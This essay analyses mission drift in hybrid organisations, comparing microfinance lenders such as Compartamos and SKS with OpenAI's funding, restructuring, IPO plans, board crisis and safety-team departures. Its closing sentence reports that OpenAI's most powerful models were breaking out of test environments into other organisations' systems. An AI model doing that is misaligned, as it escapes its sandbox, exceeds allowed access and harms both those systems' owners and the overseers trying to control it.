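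Interest rates fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points, from 39.5% to 33.6%. D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of the drop to conversion and the rest to a decline already under way. Running costs also fell, and the average number of depositors rose from about 8,000 to 53,000. At least half of the lenders stopped using donations and subsidized loans. Return on equity was below the predicted level at first and above it about five years later, but that gain did not hold up well under other statistical assumptions.

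Meanwhile the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368. It also rose relative to national income per person, so general economic growth does not explain the increase. Loans had been growing slowly before conversion, then jumped in that year and the next. If clients had become more prosperous, loans would probably have risen more gradually. The jump suggests that the lenders changed whom they served or how much they were willing to lend. Mersland told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the lenders might have moved to richer clients, or that better funding might have let them offer the same clients loans closer to what those clients needed.

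### Why a larger average loan may not be drift

Suppose a lender has 100 poor clients who borrow $100 each. It then adds 50 richer clients who borrow $500 each. Its average loan more than doubles, from $100 to $233, even though all 100 poor clients still have their loans.

Now suppose that another lender also starts with 100 poor clients, but drops 50 of them and adds 25 richer ones. It lends $17,500 to 75 people, so its average loan is also $233. The median loan is the same at both lenders too, at $100. Only a count of poor clients shows that the first lender kept all of them and the second dropped half.

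*On mission drift in microfinance institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) objects to using loan size to measure mission drift, because loans can grow for other reasons. The paper uses the term only when a lender takes on richer clients and crowds out poor ones. Larger loans to repeat borrowers don't count, and neither does cross-subsidy, in which profit from richer clients pays for loans to poorer ones.

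They also argue that drift can happen without greedy investors. In their model, a lender with a fixed budget wants to help as many people as it can, but it values helping a richer client less than a poor one. Suppose it values helping a richer client half as much, and each poor client uses up $60 of its budget after repayments. If a richer client uses up $20, the lender gets half the benefit for a third of the cost, so it does best by serving only richer clients. If a richer client uses up $40, it does best by serving only poor clients. If a richer client brings in a surplus of $20, three such clients pay for one poor client, so the lender should serve both groups.

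An outsider who sees only the average loan size cannot tell which of these situations a lender is in. Loan sizes are also hard to compare across regions. Armendáriz and Szafarz note that incomes in Latin America were about three times those in South Asia and that there were fewer very poor people to serve, so a Latin American lender could make large loans without having turned away from poorer clients.

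A low average loan size can also mislead. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi nonprofit whose main stated mission was to reduce poverty, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services. By this measure, their clients were about equally poor. But if a woman borrows $200 from each of four lenders, each will record a small loan to a poor client, and none of their averages will show that she owes $800.

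Mersland and Strøm suggest instead measuring the share of clients below a fixed poverty line, or the average loan to new customers. But the case of Compartamos shows that first loans can also grow without a change in clientele.

### Lenders that convert are different from the start

Even a perfect measure of poverty would not show that conversion caused a change. Nonprofits choose whether to convert, and those that do may already be larger, faster-growing or more interested in small businesses than in the very poor. The size of their loans might have grown even if they had stayed nonprofits.

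One way to deal with this is to pair each converted lender with a similar one that stayed a nonprofit. D'Espallier and colleagues describe two studies that did so. Frank (2008) compared 25 converted lenders with 25 others, and Chahine and Tannir (2010) compared 68 with 68. In both, the converted lenders gained more borrowers and made larger loans, and Frank also found that the proportion of women fell. Wagenaar (2014) also reported larger loans and fewer women, in a much bigger sample where only 59 lenders, about 5%, had converted. But researchers can match lenders only on what they can observe, which rarely includes managers' plans.

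D'Espallier and colleagues instead compared each lender with its own past, which removes the influence of lasting differences between lenders, such as the founders' outlook or the country's laws. But they had no comparison group of similar nonprofits to show what would have happened without conversion. If a lender converted because it had already decided to pursue larger businesses, their method would count the result of that decision as an effect of conversion. Their estimate for loan size is also cruder than the one for interest rates, because it only compares averages before and after conversion, without subtracting a predicted trend.

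The other studies are weaker on this point. Cull and colleagues could not tell which of the banks in their 2005–2009 data had once been nonprofits. *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach* tries to correct for the possibility that successful nonprofits choose to become commercial, partly by using lenders' past data. This works only if the past affects today's loans in the ways the statistical model assumes.

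Results in the wider literature also depend on data and method. Reichert combined 274 findings from 61 studies on whether microfinance lenders face a trade-off between social and financial performance. Studies based on MIX Market, a database to which lenders report voluntarily, were less likely to find a trade-off, while studies that measured efficiency were more likely to find one. Many of the largest studies, including those by Cull and colleagues, use MIX data and so may understate the trade-off.

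The studies of conversion have different weaknesses but still agree, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that loans usually get larger when a nonprofit becomes a company. The studies don't show how much of the increase shareholders caused, or whether poor clients lost access to credit.

### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian lender SKS Microfinance caused a greater scandal than Compartamos. Vikram Akula founded it as a nonprofit in the late 1990s, and it moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2005. It grew from around 200,000 borrowers in 2006 to nearly six million in 2010. Its stock market listing in August 2010 raised about $350 million. Existing owners sold slightly more than half of the shares in the offering, and the rest were new shares that raised money for more lending.

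SKS was based in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, where Spandana and other lenders were also growing fast. Many people borrowed from several lenders at once, and some took new loans to repay old ones. In the autumn of 2010, newspapers and state officials linked dozens of suicides to microfinance debts and harsh collection methods. In October the state government issued an emergency order that made lenders register and restricted how they could lend and collect. Most borrowers stopped repaying, and lenders made almost no new microfinance loans in the state. SKS shares eventually fell more than 90% from their peak.

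There is good evidence that many borrowers had too much debt. *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach* cites research by Maes and Reed that describes aggressive expansion, a saturated market and excessive lending. The suicides are harder to interpret. SKS denied that its staff were responsible. More than ten thousand people a year killed themselves in Andhra Pradesh, and the state had millions of microfinance borrowers, so some borrowers would have killed themselves even if the loans had done no harm. Abuse by loan officers may well have contributed to particular deaths, but the number of borrowers who died does not show how much the lending raised the risk.

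Field experiments cannot settle the matter either. Cull and colleagues cite six randomized trials of microcredit that found only small average effects, but loans with a small average effect could still have severely harmed a minority. One of the trials tested Spandana's loans in Hyderabad, then the capital of Andhra Pradesh, before the crisis. It measured the effect of a lender opening branches in a neighborhood, which may be very different from the effect of a family taking its fourth loan.

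In 2011, Muhammad Yunus accused lenders of mission drift and blamed commercialization, which he called a "terrible wrong turn" for microfinance (quoted in Cull 2015). Investors could have made matters worse, because they supplied the money for rapid expansion and valued SKS for its growth. This gave the company reasons to sign up borrowers faster than it could check what they already owed.

The lenders blamed the state government. The government promoted its own network of self-help groups, whose members save together and borrow from banks, so it was regulating its competitors. Its order also encouraged borrowers to stop repaying, which turned a problem of excessive debt into a collapse. This explains why the lenders failed so suddenly, but not why borrowers owed so much.

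Other countries had similar crises around that time, including Bosnia, Morocco, Pakistan and Nicaragua. Moroccan law required microcredit lenders to be nonprofits, and they still expanded too fast and lent too much, so such a crisis can happen without shareholders. The SKS listing cannot have caused most of the debt, since it came only two months before the state's order, though the company may have sped up its growth to prepare for the listing. Commercial pressure probably contributed a good deal to the crisis in Andhra Pradesh, mainly by funding and rewarding fast growth, but competition among lenders and poor credit checks would have been dangerous under any form of ownership.

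SKS may have drifted from its mission, but it still lent small sums to poor women. It failed by continuing to lend when more debt was likely to hurt some of them.

### How common is drift?

None of these studies estimates what share of lenders drifted. The evidence suggests that few have stopped serving the poor altogether, since the average loan across the industry did not rise between 1998 and 2008. Conversion was rare, and D'Espallier and colleagues cite a count of 43 converted lenders by 2006, out of thousands of nonprofits. But the converted lenders tended to be large, and by 2010 they served almost a quarter of all microfinance borrowers.

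A nonprofit lender that converts to a commercial one seems more likely than not to shift somewhat toward better-off clients. It may usually add richer clients, keep many of its poor ones and charge lower interest. Whether that counts as mission drift depends on how many poor people still get loans, which the studies of conversion did not count.

Anyone who generalizes from Compartamos and SKS will overestimate how often commercialization goes badly wrong, because both lenders were so unusual. Compartamos earned a return on equity of more than 50% when the median microfinance bank earned 10% and the median nonprofit about 3%. The lenders that can list on the stock market are mainly those with exceptional profits or growth, and people remember the listings that ended in scandal.

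They would also look for the wrong signs. Compartamos kept its interest rates high, whereas rates at the typical converted lender fell. The harm in Andhra Pradesh came from lending too much to poor people, while the main worry about conversion is that lenders will stop serving them. A lender that slowly shifts its loans from street sellers to shopkeepers, with falling interest rates and no crisis, is unlikely to make the news.

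## How does the need for capital change a mission?

Compartamos became a company because, as a charity, it could not expect banks to lend it much. OpenAI has a similar history on a far larger scale. It started in 2015 with donations, and in March 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single funding round. Funders can change an organization's mission by attaching conditions to their money, but an organization may also change its mission before anyone asks, based on what it guesses funders want.

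Resource dependence theory and the model of "amoral drift" offer two explanations of how the need for capital changes a mission. Resource dependence fits OpenAI's record much better, though amoral drift may matter more once the public can buy OpenAI's shares.

### Influence without a vote

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. They argued that organizations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. A supplier's influence is greatest when the resource is essential, when the supplier is free to withhold it, and when the organization can't easily get it elsewhere.

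When an organization depends on outside capital, the effect on its mission is hard to prove because the most effective pressure may involve no written demand. For example, a charity school might rent the only suitable building in town from a landlord who dislikes its evening classes. He has no seat on the board, but if the lease is about to expire, the board may cancel the classes before he says anything, and the minutes will record only the board's decision.

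Donors can have this kind of power too, as CGAP did when it attached profitability targets to its grant to Compartamos. An organization can protect itself by finding other funders or by making itself hard to replace. But having many funders helps only if they want different things, since twenty investors who all want a high return may constrain an organization as much as one would.

### The model of amoral drift

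*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes a different route to mission drift, in which shareholders who care about harm to others can still hand their company to someone who doesn't. For example, a public company can run a clean business that earns $100 or a dirty one that earns $150 but does $60 of damage to other people. The clean business is better for society because it produces a net benefit of $100, compared with $90 for the dirty one.

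Treat these figures as amounts per share. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight, λ, between 0 (indifference) and 1 (caring about it as much as about her own money). Asked to vote, she chooses the clean business if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ must exceed 5/6. That is a demanding standard, but it falls as the damage grows. If the damage were $500 per share, anyone with λ above 0.1 would vote for the clean business.

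Now suppose that most shareholders would vote that way and the board runs a clean business, so the shares trade at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share, whether or not he ends up with a majority. He also announces that if he wins a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Each shareholder then faces these payoffs:

| | The bid fails | The bid succeeds |
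|---|---|---|
| She sells | $120 | $120 |
| She refuses | $100 | $110 |

The shareholder makes more money by selling in both cases. Her conscience might still stop her if she thought her own sale would cause the pollution. But she is one of thousands and her shares will almost certainly not decide the result, so she feels almost no responsibility for it. The other shareholders reason the same way. The bidder buys the company for $120 a share, switches to the dirty business and gains $30 a share, although most of the people who sold to him would have voted against the switch.

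Directors who expect such a bid can keep their jobs by switching to the dirty business themselves. The shares then trade at $150, so a bidder has nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency amoral drift.

In Hart and Zingales's model, no opposite force makes dirty companies clean. A rich idealist would have to pay $150 a share for a company that would be worth $100 once she had cleaned it up, and she would rather someone else took the loss. Hart and Zingales assume that she gets no lasting satisfaction from the damage she prevents. Some philanthropists surely do, so the asymmetry is probably weaker in practice than in the model.

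Hart and Zingales also say that takeovers of this kind have largely ended in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, make it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Defenses known as poison pills in effect require a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders can vote according to their consciences. Hart and Zingales think that some drift persists because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximize the share price. They later described shareholders who pushed companies toward social goals at some cost to market value (*The New Corporate Governance*, 2022). The model is therefore more useful for showing how decent people can together produce a result that most of them oppose than for predicting what a given company will do.

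### From donations to Microsoft

In 2015 OpenAI said it would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Tech Brew (2019) quoted this statement when the company changed its structure. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, describes OpenAI's founding as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology.

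Donations freed OpenAI from investors, but it still depended on its donors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI relied on money from Elon Musk. As Musk stepped away, the other founders concluded that they needed far more capital to compete.

In 2019 OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary because it expected to spend "billions of dollars" on computing, staff and supercomputers. It promised that the subsidiary's legal duty would still be to OpenAI's charter and that people with a financial interest would hold only a minority of board seats.

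OpenAI presented this design as its own solution, not as an investor's demand. The design still had to offer a return, because people with billions of dollars to invest usually expect one. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to work free of any need for financial return. It gave up that promise less than four years later, before any funder is known to have asked it to.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the sum petty cash next to what the company would need, and in early 2023 Microsoft added $10 billion. Microsoft's formal terms were fairly mild. Like other investors, it accepted a cap on its profits, and OpenAI told investors in its contracts that the nonprofit's mission came first.

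Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mostly from its computers. The Harvard chapter says that much of Microsoft's investment probably consisted of credits for its own cloud service, which OpenAI could use only on Microsoft's machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company. Microsoft was harder to replace than an investor who supplied only money, because very few firms could have provided computing on that scale.

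This dependence mattered in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Microsoft could not vote the directors out, because the nonprofit had no shareholders, but it promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom were threatening to resign, and took a central part in the negotiations. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

Microsoft clearly had influence without a vote, but this is weaker evidence of mission drift. Microsoft may have wanted mainly to stop its largest AI partner from falling apart, and the Harvard chapter says it can only speculate about what happened. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, since its own share price fell on news of the firing.

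### The $6.6 billion condition

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit enterprise within two years. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that if it missed that deadline, OpenAI would have had to repay the money with 9% interest.

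Other accounts make the condition sound less severe. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* says that if OpenAI missed the deadline, investors could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake. If so, a missed deadline might have led to renegotiation, and many investors would probably have preferred cheaper shares in a fast-growing company to a refund.

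Under any of these versions, the condition attached a financial cost to keeping OpenAI's structure, which the company could keep for free before October 2024. Afterwards, anyone inside the company who wanted to keep it also had to say where $6.6 billion would come from, when the company had already spent about $7 billion on training models that year. In 2025, another $20 billion came to depend on the same change, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

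But OpenAI had some power to refuse its investors' terms, since it could ask for terms of its own. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* describes how it asked its backers not to fund rival companies. OpenAI may have accepted the condition because it could not get the money otherwise, or because its managers wanted to restructure anyway and lost nothing by promising to.

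In its own explanation that December, OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." Fortune (2024) noted that some investors may previously have declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual structure and cap on profits.

It seems odd that investors objected to the cap if it really was 100 times their investment. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $157 billion would reach that limit only if OpenAI became worth more than $15 trillion. Later investors may have had much lower caps, or they may have disliked the complexity more than the limit.

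Besides introducing ordinary shares, OpenAI's December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business, leaving the nonprofit with a large stake. A lawyer told Transformer that removing this control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, and the restructuring of October 2025 left the nonprofit in control. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, acknowledged that the company had made several changes because of those talks.

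The restructuring did not deter investors. Five months later, OpenAI raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By September 2026, investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI over its lifetime (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), so roughly two-thirds of that money came from this one round.

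### Why the takeover model fits OpenAI badly

OpenAI was a private company when all of these changes took place. It did not have thousands of small shareholders from whom a bidder could have bought control, so its board did not need to give up commitments to prevent a hostile takeover.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a small shareholder ignores her conscience because her decision will almost certainly make no difference. Microsoft, as an investor in OpenAI, could hardly have believed that about its own decisions. Hart and Zingales also expected private companies to give more weight to social harm than public ones do, yet OpenAI made its largest concessions to investors while it was private.

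The Harvard chapter tries to fix the idea by replacing shareholders with "superstakeholders", employees or suppliers who hold a share of future profits and also provide something the company can't replace. An ordinary supplier wants a stable customer that pays its bills. A supplier that also owns equity has more reason to favor risky strategies, because it shares in the gains if they succeed.

This describes Microsoft in 2023 well, though it is resource dependence with a stronger profit motive. It fits 2024 less well, because the restructuring condition was attached to money, not to computing or labor. Investors who supply only capital can also be powerful if a company needs enough of it, although the chapter calls the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent."

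### The plan to go public

OpenAI has been preparing for a stock market listing, which would give it the dispersed shareholders it lacked. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially filed for the listing. It was then worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It has since postponed the listing, and its reasons have varied.

Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027, partly because shares in Musk's company SpaceX had fallen sharply soon after it listed. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out 2026, citing safety. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be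 able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders."

Altman may well have been sincere. That same week a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and a series of incidents had alarmed the public. But OpenAI already had commercial reasons to wait, so the delay does not show that safety outweighed money.

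Delaying its listing also had little downside for OpenAI at that point. Investors had approached it with an offer that valued it at $1.2 trillion, and Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that new private money could let it push the listing back by one or two quarters. OpenAI thought it was worth more and sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

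OpenAI received about $11 billion in early November. By December 1, it had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). So far, OpenAI is reported to have accepted a lower price but not to have weakened any commitment.

A listing would make OpenAI more like the company in the amoral drift model, but not exactly like it. Hart and Zingales say a possible defense is a foundation that holds a large block of shares, such as the one behind the Danish brewer Carlsberg. If the OpenAI Foundation keeps its control, a hostile bidder could not take over the company just by buying shares from the public.

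The stock market could still influence OpenAI because the company needs more money. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. Its annualized revenue at the end of September was about $50 billion, so the commitments equal roughly 13 years of sales at that rate. Unless revenue grows very quickly, OpenAI will have to keep borrowing or selling shares. A fall in the share price would then make each new funding round more expensive, so managers would have a reason to avoid decisions that investors dislike, even without the threat of a takeover.

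### Does the mission need the money?

OpenAI's main defense is that its mission requires capital on this scale. In September 2025, it said that its restructuring would allow it to raise "the capital required to accomplish our mission." If that is right, accommodating investors is a way of pursuing the mission. Compartamos similarly said that high interest rates were a way of reaching more poor women.

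Part of this defense is sound. Advanced models are extremely expensive to build, and no charity has raised anything close to $122 billion in one round. If OpenAI had kept relying on donations, it would almost certainly have fallen far behind.

The mission would not necessarily have failed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest by critics of the restructuring, quotes OpenAI's Charter, which says that OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. A much smaller laboratory that published safety research might have done that. OpenAI could reply that a laboratory without leading models has little influence over how others build theirs. This is plausible, but it would justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always a competitor to keep up with. OpenAI also created part of its need for capital by choosing to sign contracts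 that it now has to pay for.

To judge whether OpenAI's mission required more capital or was distorted by it, an outsider would want to know which offers OpenAI turned down. If it refused a smaller sum, or a lower price per share, from investors who would have left the profit cap in place, that would suggest that it valued growth above the commitment. If it looked hard for such an offer and found none, the case that it had to remove the cap would be much stronger. Microsoft invested $11 billion under a cap, so capped investment was possible at that scale, but this doesn't show that anyone would have invested ten times as much.

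OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, public officials objected, and it then raised far more than before with that control still in place. So it did not need to give up nonprofit control to attract capital, whatever its managers and investors believed in 2024. Compartamos similarly kept growing after it cut its interest rates in the wake of the controversy over its listing. Managers who negotiate with funders every week may overestimate what the funders require, and an outside party can reveal the mistake by forbidding a concession.

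If OpenAI gave up a commitment only because it needed money, its managers should want to restore it, or something like it, once that need eases. They should also be able to show that some of the new money goes to things customers do not pay for. The share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to safety research would be a good measure, particularly if outsiders could compare it before and after each funding round.

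Future delays to OpenAI's listing may be more informative than the one in September, when waiting cost the company little. Private money has since proved harder to raise, and OpenAI still has to pay for chips and data centers. If it delays again for the sake of safety in 2027, the decision will probably have a financial cost.

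## How do hiring, turnover and staff shareholding change a mission?

An organization depends on its staff as well as its funders, because employees make most of its everyday decisions and can leave. Their priorities may move away from the founders' when new recruits care about other things, when the people most committed to the mission resign, or when those who stay acquire shares that pay off only if the company does well.

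Hiring, turnover and staff shareholding could each reduce the proportion of staff who would defend a mission, so a fall in that proportion is not enough to identify the cause. Suppose a social enterprise employs 100 people, 80 of whom would oppose a profitable project that harmed its clients. It then hires 300 more, of whom only 90 would oppose it. Opponents fall from 80% of the staff to about 43%, although nobody has left or changed their mind. If 40 of the original opponents then resign, and their replacements oppose the project at the same rate as the other recruits, the figure falls to about 36%. Giving everyone shares might lower it further by changing the minds of people who stay.

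### Two ways to staff a lender

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian microfinance lenders that hired very differently. BancoSol, which became a bank in 1992, needed employees who understood both lending and social work. Few candidates had experience in both, so it recruited some people from each field and planned to train them to work together. Francisco Otero, its first chief executive, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers."

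The training did not achieve this. *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Battilana, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups grew to resent each other and fought so often that BancoSol could hardly operate. The former social workers cared most about getting loans to poor entrepreneurs, and the former bankers cared most about repayment and interest. If a market trader missed two payments because her child was ill, the former social workers might have wanted to give her more time and the former bankers to collect.

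Caja Los Andes opened three years after BancoSol and learned from its troubles. It hired college graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers, because it expected people without old habits to find it easier to pursue both goals. It also tied their pay to the number and quality of their loans, and chose the quality criteria to keep the social mission first. This approach slowed its early growth, but Battilana and colleagues judge that it lasted better. BancoSol later adopted a similar approach.

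The comparison shows that a mixed staff can produce conflict severe enough to stop an organization from working. It cannot show how often this happens, or that hiring inexperienced people made Los Andes more stable. Los Andes could also learn from BancoSol's mistakes, had its own pay system and grew more slowly at first, any of which may have helped. BancoSol's later history doesn't isolate the effect of hiring either, because other things probably changed too. *Banco Solidario S.A* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016) describes a broader recovery strategy that the bank followed from 2000 to 2004. Battilana and Dorado themselves say that hiring and training can only partly reduce the tension between social and financial aims.

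BancoSol's average loan grew after it became a bank, but it kept lending to very small businesses, so its staff conflict did not amount to mission drift. If it had hired only former bankers, they would probably have quarreled less, but the bank would probably have drifted more from its mission. Battilana and colleagues warn that recruits who all come from one sector tend to get along but are likely to fall back on the habits of their previous jobs. Some quarreling may therefore be a healthy sign, because it means that staff are still defending both the social and the commercial goals.

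Specialists can also work together if they have a way to settle their disputes. Battilana describes French social enterprises that hire long-term unemployed people, sell what they produce and prepare them for other jobs. Production supervisors want the workers on the production line earning revenue, while social workers want time to help them with housing, health and job applications. In data from 2003 to 2007, the enterprises that did well socially and financially held regular discussions in which the two groups argued over these trade-offs until they agreed.

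Promotion matters too. At a large European cooperative bank that Battilana and her colleagues studied, a candidate for promotion reported seeing "many brilliant people fail" for not embracing the bank's values enough. But the evidence so far consists mostly of case studies, and Battilana calls for more systematic research on hiring and training.

New staff can change an organization without anyone intending it. Kent and Dacin, in *Bankers at the Gate*, argue that ideas from commercial banking gradually displaced the aim of reducing poverty in microfinance, and that this can happen inadvertently. OpenAI may have gone through something similar, because a research laboratory that starts selling products needs people who know how to sell. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), it recruited an executive from the security company Wiz to run its sales in August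 2026, while it was trying to overtake Anthropic among business customers. But any company with customers needs a head of sales, so this hire does not show that recruitment changed OpenAI's mission. Showing that would require evidence that newer employees decide differently from older ones when safety and revenue conflict.

### Shares and the power to leave

Compartamos let its managers own shares, which gave them a reason to want high profits. AI developers also let much of their staff own shares, and these employees would be far harder to replace than Compartamos's managers. This makes them what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, calls superstakeholders, as Microsoft was.

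Young companies pay in shares because they rarely have enough cash to outbid others for scarce talent. But shares change what an employee stands to gain from risk. Suppose a company can choose between a cautious plan that will make it worth $100 million and a reckless one that has an even chance of making it worth $300 million or nothing. An employee who earns only a salary prefers the cautious plan, which keeps her in work. If she also owns 1% of the company, the cautious plan gives her $1 million and the reckless one an average of $1.5 million. Fear of losing her job might still hold her back, but the chapter points out that skilled AI developers can easily find another.

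An ordinary shareholder with the same 1% would have the same financial motive but much less power. He could vote against the directors, sue them or campaign for a change of policy. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures largely to withstand such pressure, but those structures give little protection against employees who can cripple the company by resigning together. The chapter therefore predicts that both companies will drift toward profit, and suggests linking share awards to safety as one remedy.

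However, staff can also defend the mission by threatening to resign. Engineers who refused to work on a dangerous product would have as much leverage as engineers who wanted their shares to rise. A researcher who has already sold some shares may also find it easier to resign on principle, because she can live without the salary. Widespread share ownership makes staff more likely to side with profit in a dispute, but their beliefs about the mission still affect which side they take.

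### The dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the board soon reinstated him.

The employees had a lot of money at stake and had previously had few chances to sell their shares. According to the Harvard chapter, outside investors responded to the dismissal by pulling out of planned purchases of employees' shares, and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the company issued few new shares in between, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price was worth almost $2.8 million at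 the new one.

The chapter interprets these events as superstakeholders defeating a board that tried to protect the mission. It speculates that the directors, remote from daily work, misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react.

The employees gave a different reason in their letter. They said the board had shown itself unfit to oversee OpenAI and had not backed up its allegations despite repeated requests. An employee with no shares could have signed for that reason. She would have seen the directors remove a chief executive without a proper explanation, then persist when this threatened to break up the organization. If her colleagues had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued inside an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit board above it. She might reasonably have thought the board was endangering the mission.

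It is also unclear how far the dispute concerned the mission. A former director quoted in the chapter said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission." But a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI's new leadership stood to benefit from that conclusion, so it does not settle the matter. Still, if the directors were not trying to stop an unsafe product, the employees who opposed them were not necessarily choosing profit over safety.

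Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings could help separate the two explanations. If money was the main motive, those with valuable shares should have been much more likely to sign. But over 90% of the staff signed, so the two groups can't have differed much, and some people probably signed because everyone around them had. The threat also fits poorly with the financial explanation, because employees who carried it out might have destroyed the value of their own shares, unless Microsoft made up the loss. But they may have expected the board to give in first.

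The chapter's account of the employees' power is better supported than its account of their motives. The directors had legal authority and no shareholders to answer to, but neither helped them once most of the staff were ready to leave. The directors who left had been more focused on AI safety than their successors, who came mostly from senior posts in government and the technology industry. Any later board at OpenAI knows that it will struggle to remove a chief executive whom the employees want to keep, which protects the mission only as long as the employees put it first.

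### Departures from the safety teams

Resignations could gradually change what the employees want. When a hybrid becomes more commercial, the less idealistic employees may sometimes leave first, though many people assume that the idealists will. Doering and Wry (2022), in *Challenges of Supporting Necessity Entrepreneurs*, propose that loan officers at commercial microfinance lenders become more likely to quit when they serve the poor, because the fieldwork is hard and few of them joined to fight poverty. If so, poor borrowers could lose access to credit without any manager deciding to stop lending to them.

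The best-known departures from OpenAI seem closer to the usual pattern. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Sutskever had been one of the directors who dismissed Altman, though he soon regretted it and signed the employees' letter.

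Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that OpenAI had more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. The promise of computing power matters more here than either man's general remarks because it has a date and a number. If OpenAI delivered much less than the promised 20%, that would be good evidence of drift. Leike's complaint suggests it did, but he did not say how much the team received.

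On September 25, 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. The same day, Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, and two prominent researchers announced they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission within the company. The team was always small, and in early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

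*OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* (Particle.news) reports that OpenAI presented the change as routine and said the team's members would do similar work in other groups. The company did not say which groups they had joined or whom they would report to. Achiam was made "chief futurist" to study how AI may reshape society. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that he still described his role as serving the mission. By August he had left the company.

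Closing a safety team does not necessarily weaken safety work. A researcher who sits with the engineers building a product may have more influence than one in a separate department whose reports nobody reads. But she may also spend her time meeting product deadlines, with no manager responsible for backing her objections. To tell which has happened, outsiders would need to know whether the reassigned staff still have time set aside for safety work and any power to delay a release.

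Several other senior people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios lists Achiam, the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization, just as those models were breaking out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

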